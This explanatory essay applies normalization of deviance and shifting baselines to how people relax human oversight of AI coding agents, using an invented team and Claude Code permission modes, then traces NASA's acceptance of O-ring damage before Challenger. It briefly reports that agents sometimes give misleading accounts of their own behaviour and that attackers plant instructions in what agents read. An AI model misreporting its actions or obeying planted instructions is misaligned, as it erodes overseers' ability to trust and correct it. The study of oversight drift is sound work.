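# Normalization of deviance and shifting baselines in the human oversight of AI

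## What the claim says

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept a known departure from its own standard. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* with a flaw its engineers knew about. Since 2025, several writers have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, mainly to oversight, meaning what people do to check, limit or stop an AI system's actions. They argue that when people supervise AI less and nothing visibly goes wrong, their sense of how much risk is normal changes, and the next reduction starts from that lower level of supervision.

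Imagine a software team that starts using a coding agent in January to edit files, run commands and install packages. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. At first, the team requires an engineer to approve every action before the agent takes it. The engineers answer hundreds of prompts, nearly always with yes, and the month passes without incident. In February the agent needs approval only for risky actions, such as deletions. Once, somebody approves the deletion of the wrong folder without reading the prompt closely, and a colleague restores it from a backup. In March the team turns on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking for confirmation, and the engineers look over the finished code at the end of the day. By April nobody on the team thinks of this oversight as relaxed.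 When someone proposes giving the agent access to the live customer database, the team discusses how big a step that is from the March arrangement, and nobody compares it with the January rule.

An uneventful period is a stretch of operation without visible serious harm, with or without anomalies. February still counts as one because, although the folder was an anomaly, the team had a backup.

Although the team is invented, its settings are real permission modes in Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes them. In Manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The acceptEdits mode, for users who would rather review changes afterwards, lets the agent change files in its working directory and run some common file commands, including deletions, without asking. In auto mode, a second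 AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. The bypassPermissions mode removes nearly all prompts and checks. Switching to a mode with less human review takes little effort. Where auto mode is available, a Manual mode prompt to approve a shell command can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves that command and ends routine approvals for the session.

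### Approving, watching and reviewing

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They trace the common phrase for this, "human in the loop", to several sources. In aviation, the human is the operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is the person who must authorize consequential actions, and in machine learning, it is the person whose feedback helps to train the system. Someone using a coding agent may do all of these jobs while also trying to finish their own work.

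Approval before each action is the form of oversight that can stop a harmful step before it happens. But according to Mitchell and colleagues, the approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, foresee its side effects and keep the agent's larger plan in mind. People who face a long run of prompts tend to stop doing this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users click "approve" without paying close attention to what they are approving. Oversight can therefore weaken without any change in settings, as it did on the day the team lost its folder.

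Live monitoring means watching an agent as it works, with the power to interrupt it. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 legal analysis, treats this combination as necessary for meaningful oversight but also describes its practical problems. Agents act at a speed and scale that people cannot match, some direct other agents, and an emergency stop or rollback may not work once an agent has done something irreversible. Even someone with enough time to watch faces a dense stream of reasoning, tool calls and messages between components.

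In March, the team only reviews work afterwards. This interrupts nobody, and it may be enough for code that has not yet gone to customers, but it comes too late for a payment or message that has already gone out. Mitchell and colleagues add that people reviewing the outputs of AI systems miss many of the errors, and that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

A team that moves from approval to review changes both how much it checks and which harms it can still prevent. The number of approvals alone is a poor measure of oversight, because autonomy (how much an agent may do without a person's approval) can rise while engineers put the time they save into closer monitoring. In auto mode, the human part of the checking shrinks while an automated part grows. People are then doing less oversight, but this doesn't establish whether the risk has risen.

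### Normalization, shifting baselines and ratchets

Normalization of deviance differs from ordinary carelessness in that the group has its own standard and its members know they are departing from it. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) gives the everyday example of a driver who glances at a text message, arrives safely, does it again, and begins to believe that the habit is safe. The driver knows throughout that the habit breaks the rule.

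In a widely used paraphrase, repeated in Patient Safety Learning's *Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance*, people become so accustomed to deviant behaviour that they no longer consider it deviant, although outsiders still do. The paraphrase doesn't explain how this happens. In a passage of her book quoted by Times Higher Education, Vaughan wrote that "engineers and managers together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on as they kept seeing, and explaining, evidence of a problem. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts people who have normalized a departure from a safety norm, and believe that what they are doing is safe, with the "amoral calculator", who weighs the advantages and disadvantages of breaking the norm and breaks it knowingly.

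A formal decision therefore does not settle whether deviance was normalized. The team in the example could still have normalized deviance if it had met in February, recorded the change and rewritten its rule. Vaughan found that the actions she had first taken for violations at NASA were consistent with NASA's rules. The distinction depends on the reason for the new rule. If the engineers examined which actions could do damage and what would contain it, they revised their standard, but if their only reason was that January had passed without incident, they may have normalized a departure from the old one.

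In a shifting baseline, the reference point itself changes because people compare the present with what they first knew or remember instead of the original state. The idea comes from fisheries science, where Daniel Pauly observed in 1995 that each generation of scientists tends to treat the fish stocks it saw early in its career as the natural level. Suppose an engineer joins the team in April. She has never approved an agent's actions one by one, so she sees the end-of-day review as normal practice. She does not need to justify the departure from the earlier practice because she does not know it happened.

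If asked about the original rule, the founding members can state it and will give reasons why it no longer applies, while the newcomer cannot state it. Both processes can occur in one team when the founders normalize a departure from the rule and recruits inherit the result. The security researcher Johann Rehberger describes both in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He writes that "temporary" shortcuts become the new baseline and that organizations later forget why the guardrails existed. Norm drift, the gradual movement of what counts as acceptable, is a convenient name for both processes.

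A software company can also change the starting point for everyone at once. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval of every file write and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called that default purposefully conservative. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode unless the user or organization chooses another mode or circumstances require one. A person who installs the program today begins roughly where the imaginary team ended up in March. Apart from a one-time notice, little in that person's own experience would show that oversight had been reduced.

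A ratchet is a process that moves easily in one direction and resists moving back. This term has also been used in fisheries research, where it covers more than shifting baselines. *Fisheries managed to rebuild ecosystems* (Pitcher, 2001) describes three ratchets behind the depletion of the seas. The first is cognitive, and it is the only one that depends on what people regard as normal. The baseline of abundance shifts with each generation, as Pauly had said. The second is ecological, because local extinctions are hard to undo. The third is economic, because owners borrow to buy more catching power and must then keep fishing to repay the loan.

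Oversight could also get stuck in different ways. The team might promise customers a pace of delivery that it can keep only with auto-approve on, a commitment like the boat owner's loan. Or its engineers might lose the skill to judge the agent's work, a danger that Mitchell and colleagues attribute to long use of automation. In either case, the engineers could remember the January rule and want it back but be unable to restore it. A lasting decline in oversight is therefore not by itself a sign that norms have moved.

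### Four parts that can fail separately

Barkett and colleagues write that each generation of systems that AI developers deploy without catastrophe expands the implicit safety baseline for the next. This claim combines several assertions, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

- Oversight falls. This fails if people merely change its form. The engineers might stop approving commands in March and spend the same hours testing the agent's work and interrupting it when it goes astray.
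- People accept the fall because nothing happened. Here the cause of the acceptance is at issue. The engineers might have accepted auto-approve after a careful trial, or because a manager set a deadline, and in neither case would the quiet months have done the persuading. Rehberger's phrase for the reasoning that the claim requires is "it worked last time", which the programmer Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, picked out when he recommended the essay.
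- The accepted level becomes the new reference. A team can live with a lower level for months and still regard it as an exception. Had the engineers measured the database proposal against their January rule, they would have seen three reductions in a row and not one modest step.
- The reference does not return when conditions change. The relevant change may be a new model behind the agent, a more sensitive task or an attacker who has learned to plant instructions in the material that the agent reads. If the team goes back to approving every action when the agent gains access to customer data, its standard has followed the risk and there is no ratchet.

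The parts of the claim also require different kinds of observation. Usage logs can show whether approvals declined, but not why users were content with the decline or what they compared it with. That requires knowing what people said and believed at the time. The last part takes longest to observe, because nobody can tell whether a standard returns until something happens that should bring it back.

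### Competition and earned trust as explanations

Competitive pressure could produce the same decline without changing what people regard as safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, describes the mechanism among developers. When one company spends less on safety and gains speed, the others feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while their positions in the race stay about the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies the fear of falling behind as one of the motives. On this account, the engineers in the example still know in April that their January practice was safer. They turned on auto-approve because a rival team was shipping faster, and they would turn it off again if the rival slowed down or if everyone had to follow the same rule.

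Production pressure is the broader term for pressure from schedules, budgets or output targets, with or without a competitor. Oversight of agents is prone to it because agents are meant to work alone. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic that human review of every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or multiply in parallel. Production pressure and norm drift can also occur together. In *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), an interview with the American Sociological Association's culture section, Vaughan said that the belief in acceptable risk at NASA formed at the micro level, while a "culture of production" at the macro level pushed it forward. Pressure may start a decline that changed norms then keep in place. The explanations differ on what people believe about the risk and what they do once the pressure lifts, so any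 test between them has to examine those beliefs and actions.

The more favourable explanation is that better systems have earned people's trust. Anthropic studied how its customers use Claude Code and found a gradual move towards auto-approve. In the text of the study that The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company interprets this as "a steady accumulation of trust", but allows that some users may be adjusting a cautious default to their own taste. On this account, the January rule was too strict for the agent the team had. The engineers watched it handle hundreds of commands, found little worth refusing and moved their attention to where it was more useful. A replacement for the human check can strengthen the case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every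 measure the company tested, though the company was judging its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that it is a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the security claims.

Earned trust and norm drift are hard to tell apart from inside the team because both develop over the same months without incident. Earned trust is based on what those months showed about a particular agent doing a particular kind of work, so it no longer applies if either changes. The database proposal in April changes the work. Engineers whose trust rests on evidence would want to see how the agent behaves around customer data before letting it act there unsupervised, and they might go back to approving each action for a while. Engineers whose norms have drifted would cite March as reason enough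 to skip that step.

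## How O-ring damage became acceptable before Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster, one of two rockets that helped lift the shuttle for the first two minutes of flight. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the booster motors, had found gas damage in such joints after earlier flights but kept launching. The main source on how this happened is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The Commission gathered memoranda, problem reports and presentation charts from the years before the accident, so readers can trace the standard for the joint as it was recorded at the time.

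### The joint and its two seals

Each motor held its fuel in four steel sections, which workers stacked at the launch site. Engineers call the connections between these sections field joints. At each joint, a rim on one section (the tang) slid into a U-shaped channel on the next (the clevis). Two O-rings, thin loops of rubber that ran round the booster, sealed the gap between them. The primary ring had to hold back the gas, and the secondary ring had to take over if the primary failed. Another joint, with its own pair of O-rings, connected the motor to its nozzle.

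Asbestos-filled putty lay between the burning fuel and the rings. At ignition, pressure inside the motor would push the putty outward, compressing the air in front of the primary ring, which would force the ring into the gap and seal it. Thiokol had based its design on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had only one O-ring in each joint. The shuttle booster's rings took the main force of combustion with only putty to protect them, whereas the Titan's designers did not intend its ring to take that force, and the insulation of neighbouring Titan sections fitted tightly together.

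The original standard allowed no erosion of the O-rings. According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn rubber away. A second standard, concerning the backup, came from NASA's shuttle requirements, under which a system of this kind had to be able to suffer one failure and still end the mission safely.

Doubts about the backup O-ring arose before the shuttle first flew. In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a steel motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case held, but the tang and clevis bent away from each other, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. This movement, which the engineers called joint rotation, widened the gap by up to 0.052 inches and reduced the compression on the O-rings just when they had to seal.

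Thiokol's engineers doubted that it would cause serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed strongly. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief John Miller signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and the second, a year later, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

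In November 1980, NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R on its list of critical items. The 1 meant a failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and the R meant there was a backup. Yet in the same entry, NASA recorded that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle program, told the Commission that, based on that wording, he would have classified the joint as 1 rather than 1R.

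### From no erosion to a single seal

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten 53 thousandths of an inch into a primary O-ring in a field joint. They never found deeper damage to a primary ring in any field joint they recovered. The design standard required the rings to stay free of damage, so the joint had failed. But Marshall did not give the damage a number in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the headquarters review before the next flight. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty had focused the gas into a jet, and began testing other ways to apply it. NASA kept the standard but launched again after finding the damage, and nobody had to justify that decision to headquarters.

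NASA next relaxed the standard for the backup, this time in writing. Tests in 1982 finally convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring could not serve as a backup once the joint had rotated. In December they changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, a single point of failure, and listed the loss of mission, vehicle and crew as the expected result of a leak. A joint without a backup did not meet the shuttle's requirements, so NASA had to either change the joint or exempt it. Headquarters signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight, which officially made one working seal enough. The Thiokol engineer Howard McIntosh wrote the justification, which relied on the Titan's record, pressure tests and ground firings.

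The people who handled the waiver did not see it as a large concession. Glynn Lunney, then the program's manager, testified to the Rogers Commission that he had expected two working seals on most flights, and only one when small errors in the parts' dimensions added up. Michael Weeks, who signed for headquarters, said the boosters were among the least worrisome parts of the program. McIntosh had thought his tests were enough to restore the joint's 1R rating, and Thiokol and Marshall kept describing the joint as 1R in their documents long after December 1982. Two NASA officials, including Aldrich, told interviewers NASA approved the waiver so that the sixth flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

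### One flight in five steps

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan identifies a recurring five-step sequence in these decisions: a signal of potential danger, an official act acknowledging increased risk, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and the launch. Normalization happens in the fourth step, when the group adopts a standard that covers what it has just found. Records in the Commission's report show that shuttle mission 41-C, flown in April 1984, went through all five steps.

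1. The signal came from the previous mission, 41-B, in February 1984. Gas had damaged primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint, and the field joint's ring had a charred patch about an inch long.
2. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a record in its tracking system, which it had not done in 1981. At the readiness reviews, the meetings at which contractors and then successive levels of NASA certify that a shuttle is fit to fly, the erosion now counted as a "technical issue".
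3. Thiokol reviewed the evidence and calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch. In the laboratory, a ring with 95 thousandths missing had still sealed at about three times the pressure inside the motor.
4. Marshall concluded on 8 March that the problem was no constraint on future launches. On 30 March headquarters approved the flight and explicitly accepted the possibility of some erosion.
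5. NASA launched on 6 April. The boosters came back with more erosion in a nozzle joint and signs of heat on a ring in a field joint.

Before this sequence, any erosion was a departure from the design. Afterwards, reviewers accepted erosion of up to 90 thousandths of an inch because a ring could lose 95 and still seal. A Commission staff member later pointed out that this left a margin of about 5 percent. The new standard resembled good engineering, with a predicted maximum, a tested limit and a gap between the two. But reviewers were now asking how much of the ring the gas would burn, rather than whether gas would reach it, as the designers had.

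The review did include objections. Keith Coates of Marshall complained that Thiokol had not supplied data to justify its confidence in a damaged ring and that its plan for resolving the problem was very weak. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, wrote that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's and recommended a panel to study the putty. Headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals, but Marshall and Thiokol did not deliver the final response until August 1985, when NASA had already flown eight missions after 41-C.

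Part of the increase in damage came from a safety check. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. Because putty could hide a leak at low pressure, NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast made more holes in the putty, and each hole could direct a jet of gas at the ring. On the first nine flights, inspectors found one damaged field joint. After the pressure reached 200, more than half the missions had damage or leakage in a field joint. As the pressure increased, the share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent. Thiokol and Marshall knew about the effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal. The more frequent damage alarmed them less because they could explain it.

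### The cold flight and the launch constraint

On 24 January 1985, NASA launched mission 51-C with the joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the coldest so far. Hot gas blew past the primary ring in two field joints, and in one of them heat reached the secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, examined the hardware and found the grease between the rings jet black. He regarded this as a different kind of damage. A jet of gas erodes a ring that has already sealed, but in a blow-by the gas flows around a ring that has not yet sealed and removes the rubber much faster.

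In February, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the blow-by more likely and that it could happen again on the next flight. Thiokol concluded, in words quoted by the Rogers Commission, that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, took an 18-page analysis to the next level of review. By the time the analysis reached headquarters, two weeks after Thiokol's presentation, it was a single chart. The chart omitted temperature and listed the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, although NASA had ruled two years earlier that the joint had no redundancy. NASA, which in 1984 had accepted erosion of a ring that sealed, now also accepted gas getting past the primary ring and heating the secondary.

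Thiokol described the weather before the flight as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made a repeat seem unlikely. Its engineers still tested how the rubber behaved in the cold. They squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75 degrees, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

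In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found worse damage. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held. This damage was unacceptable even by the 1984 standard, and in July Mulloy imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's 1980 rule, a constraint blocked launches until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

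Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint obliged the team to bring the problem to each readiness review and check whether the latest observations were still within its experience. This was much weaker than the written rule, which required someone to show that the failure would not recur. On Mulloy's reading, it was enough that nothing had gone beyond what the program had seen and analysed. His technical argument was that the failed joint had passed a leak check at only 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which the putty could have hidden a leak, and that all later nozzle joints would get the stronger test.

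Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why a failed prediction for the nozzle joint had not cast doubt on the prediction for the field joints. Mulloy answered that the field joints already got the stronger test. He had put no constraint on the field joints, and one of them failed on *Challenger*. Neither headquarters nor the program office in Houston learned that any constraint existed.

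By this time some engineers were alarmed. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that the company had been wrong to accept flying while it looked for a solution, and that a field joint could fail and cause loss of life. On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every case of O-ring damage. They recommended faster work on a repair but advised that flights could safely continue. The Rogers Commission judged that this briefing alone was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members soon complained of delays, and Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began his October report with the word "HELP!"

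In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Thiokol engineer Brian Russell wrote the request to close the O-ring problem while his team was still looking for a repair. He explained that he did it "because I was asked to do it". Five days before the *Challenger* launch, the staff of the tracking system marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it nobody raised the constraint at the last reviews. Commissioner Robert Hotz suggested to him that the limits had risen along with the damage, and Mulloy agreed.

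### The evening of 27 January 1986

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon, and in the evening they presented their concerns by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that sealing a joint with cold rubber instead of warm was like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He feared that the cold would slow the primary ring so much that the joint would open too far for the secondary ring to help. Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees.

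The limit of 53 degrees shows how far the standard had moved, even among the engineers who opposed the launch. It was the temperature of the January 1985 flight, after which Boisjoly had found black grease between the rings. In 1981 such a flight would have been evidence that the joint did not work, but the engineers now treated it as the edge of the safe range. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal circumstances, meaning within the range of temperatures at which the shuttle had already flown.

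Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation and asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could not. Someone pointed out that an October 1985 flight at 75 degrees had also left soot behind a ring. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, said he could not recommend launching and asked for a five-minute break to confer with his colleagues.

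The break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again against launching, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and gave up when they saw they were not getting through. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. The managers had no new test results. They reasoned that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst flight so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Mulloy later testified that the figure for the field joint was two and a half times, rather than three.

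Lund told the Commission that he changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that the booster was ready to fly, he said, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not do it. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, because five of the joints held on launch day. Barkett and colleagues attribute the reversal to production pressure that had built up as the launch schedule slipped. Lund's and Boisjoly's testimony suggests a more sudden change. Both said that the reversal went against the normal practice of readiness reviews, and Lund said that he noticed it only days later.

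*Challenger*'s joints were at about 31 degrees, and comparing the temperatures of earlier flights with and without O-ring damage might have helped the engineers. The participants looked only at the flights with damage and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, it counted three cases of damage in twenty flights at 66 degrees or above, and damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below.

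The dispute never reached the officials who made the final decision to launch. Mulloy thought the matter belonged at his level and that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. At five in the morning he told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the disagreement and its outcome, but neither man informed Aldrich or headquarters. In its chapter on NASA's safety staff, the Commission adds that nobody had thought to invite a safety or quality engineer to the teleconference.

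### Trading safety for schedule

The simplest explanation is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and flew anyway because delay was expensive. This would make them the "amoral calculators" described in research on corporate crime. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, similarly summarizes the official verdict as being that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Rogers Commission went further and found that Thiokol's management reversed itself on the evening before the launch "in order to accommodate a major customer". Other episodes also support this explanation, including the waiver a week before the sixth flight, the request to close an unsolved problem and Mulloy's remark about April.

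Vaughan began her research with a version of this hypothesis. To test for misconduct, she chose the three most controversial alleged violations in the Commission's report and found that they were within NASA's rules, according to a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. For example, some commissioners took a waiver to mean that a manager had set a rule aside at will, but NASA had a formal procedure for granting waivers.

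A calculating manager could use a lawful waiver, so following the rules is not enough to clear anyone. The stronger evidence against the amoral calculator explanation is the behaviour of people who had little reason to calculate. For most of the period, Thiokol's engineers defended the joint while engineers at Marshall, the customer, criticized it. Boisjoly accepted flights within the temperature range that he knew. Hardy refused to overrule the contractor, and NASA had called off the launch that same day because of the wind. Vaughan also considered what a manager acting purely out of self-interest would have done. Postponing would have delayed the launch by some days, while losing a shuttle would stop the whole program, so even a selfish manager who believed that the joint was likely to fail had good reason to wait.

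### Success as evidence

If the managers were not knowingly gambling, they must have come to believe that the joint was safe enough. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that he thought they had been persuaded by a bad argument, that NASA could accept a risk again because it had accepted it before and the flight had succeeded. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The designers had not expected any erosion, so erosion meant that the joint was working in a way they did not understand, and nobody could be confident that the erosion would not be worse on the next flight.

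Feynman's criticism of the "safety factor of three" follows from this. Officials had noted that the damage on the cold flight of January 1985 went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in the laboratory. Feynman asked his readers to imagine a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Engineers would say that the design had failed, not that it had a safety factor of three, because a safety factor exists to cover unexpected loads and hidden flaws, and the bridge had cracked under a load it should have carried easily. He also found that Thiokol's model for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to data for a similar material, and that some of the data points lay at twice the predicted value. A ring could therefore erode twice as much as predicted without anything unusual having happened.

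Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines, which a different company built and whose engineering he generally admired. NASA had apparently begun with the US aviation regulator's rule, under which a part could run for half as long as two test samples had run without failure, and a crack in a turbine blade counted as a failure. When cracks appeared in the blades of one pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at the full 1,375 seconds instead of half that time. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, because inspectors would find a crack before it grew dangerous. Feynman conceded that this might be true but doubted that anyone knew it. The case matters to the explanation because it involved neither Thiokol nor an argument on the eve of a launch.

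Feynman suspected that managers were exaggerating the shuttle's reliability, possibly for the benefit of outsiders, because their estimates were so far above those of the working engineers. He showed that the reasoning for accepting O-ring damage was faulty, but he did not explain why so many trained people had found it convincing for so long.

In *Challenger*, an article on how organizations learn from experience, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) partly explain how the damage became acceptable. They argue that repeated success and gradual acclimatization change decision-makers' beliefs about their chances of succeeding again. Meanwhile, engineers and managers pursue partly conflicting goals as both try to learn from what has happened. Starbuck and Milliken call the result fine-tuning, a series of adjustments that each make success a little less likely. As long as nothing breaks, experience gives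 people no reason to stop, so the adjustments continue until a serious failure.

The history of the joint fits this account only in part. The leak check is a good case of fine-tuning, since NASA made a deliberate adjustment for good reasons and it increased the damage. But the most important changes were reactions to damage that nobody had chosen, and not all of them reduced safety. Marshall gave the joint a more severe classification in 1982 and imposed a constraint in 1985, and Thiokol formed a task force. NASA then issued one waiver for the new classification and six for the constraint. Starbuck and Milliken explain why confidence grew during quiet periods better than they explain why a formal warning had so little effect.

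### Vaughan's three causes

The first of the three parts of Vaughan's answer is the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers at Thiokol and Marshall who dealt with the joint for years. They used a technical argument to accept the first erosion, which set a precedent, and they judged each new case against the last. The nature of the danger signals made this easy. Some were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with damage, as in October and November 1984. Others were weak, such as the one from a single cold flight after freakish weather. By 1985 damage was so frequent that it had become routine. The trend is clear to someone who sees the whole list after the accident, but the group saw one case at a time and missed it.

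The second part is the culture of production. Congress and the White House had given NASA a tight budget for the shuttle, and NASA had promised frequent and economical flights. Cost had already been a major factor in 1973, when NASA chose Thiokol. According to the Rogers Commission, the selection board ranked the company last of four for design and development, but its cost advantage outweighed the technical criticisms.

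Vaughan holds that this pressure rarely took the form of a choice between safety and schedule. She argues that people at NASA had absorbed the schedule's demands into their idea of normal engineering. They expected a complex vehicle to have anomalies and a competent team to repair them between flights, and they expected anyone who wanted to stop the flights to give a reason in numbers. The August 1985 briefing, which advised continuing to fly while speeding up the repair, would have seemed like ordinary good practice to the people who wrote it. Production pressure had helped make delay the decision that needed justification. An investigator could therefore question everyone involved and find nobody who remembered sacrificing safety.

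Her third cause is structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers even when nobody hides it. An example is the reduction of 18 pages to one chart before the headquarters review in February 1985. People at each level passed on what they considered important, and those at the top could not know what had been left out. This also helped protect the group's beliefs, because outsiders who might have found the erosion shocking heard only that it was acceptable.

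The Commission judged some of the same facts more harshly. It described a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems and resolve them internally, which suggests that managers preferred to work this way, in addition to any effect of the organization's structure. The launch constraint partly supports this reading, since NASA's procedures required Marshall to report constraints to the program office and Marshall did not report this one.

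### Culture or power

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some complex and tightly connected systems will inevitably have accidents. In the afterword to the 1999 edition, he objected that Vaughan had explained the launch decision by culture rather than power. The engineers who knew most about the joint had recommended against the launch, and managers with authority over them had reversed the recommendation. He thought that explaining this by shared beliefs obscured who had overruled whom and the responsibility that comes with authority.

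Much of the testimony from Thiokol supports him. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, that the managers did not poll the engineers, and that he felt the managers were under great pressure to launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing with Marshall's managers while his colleagues conferred in Utah. He told them that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's qualified temperature range. He understood the lower limit to be 40 degrees. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which stays warm long after the air turns cold. McDonald thought this reading asinine. Vaughan's finding that the managers kept to the rules that evening therefore depends on a reading that an experienced participant rejected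 at the time.

Part of Vaughan's reply is that her account includes power but locates it higher up. In her 1997 article *The Trickle-Down Effect*, she traced the engineers' working conditions to decisions by political leaders and NASA's top administrators about budgets, schedules and goals. Those people exercised power over the launch without taking part in the teleconference, and she holds them responsible for the consequences. Blaming only the managers who took part would leave their successors working under the same conditions.

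She argues that both sides in the teleconference followed their usual norms. Marshall's engineers and managers routinely attacked a contractor's analysis and expected data in reply. When engineers could not settle a question with data, managers decided it. Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. Hardy said that the discussion had been much like earlier ones about readiness for flight. But Lund and Boisjoly testified that one thing, the burden of proof, was the opposite of what they were used to.

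Vaughan's account is most convincing for 1981 to 1985, when engineers and managers both signed analyses that accepted the damage, and people seldom objected. It is weaker for the evening before the launch, when the engineers had not relaxed their 53-degree limit any further and a manager had to overrule them. But years of agreeing to fly with eroded rings had weakened the engineers' case, because they could no longer argue that erosion was itself a reason to stop. They had to show that cold would make it worse, which they could not do with the data they had.

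Ebeling's standard stayed closer to the original. In December 1985 he told fellow task force members that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Rogers Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

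## How standards slip: shifting baselines and models of drift

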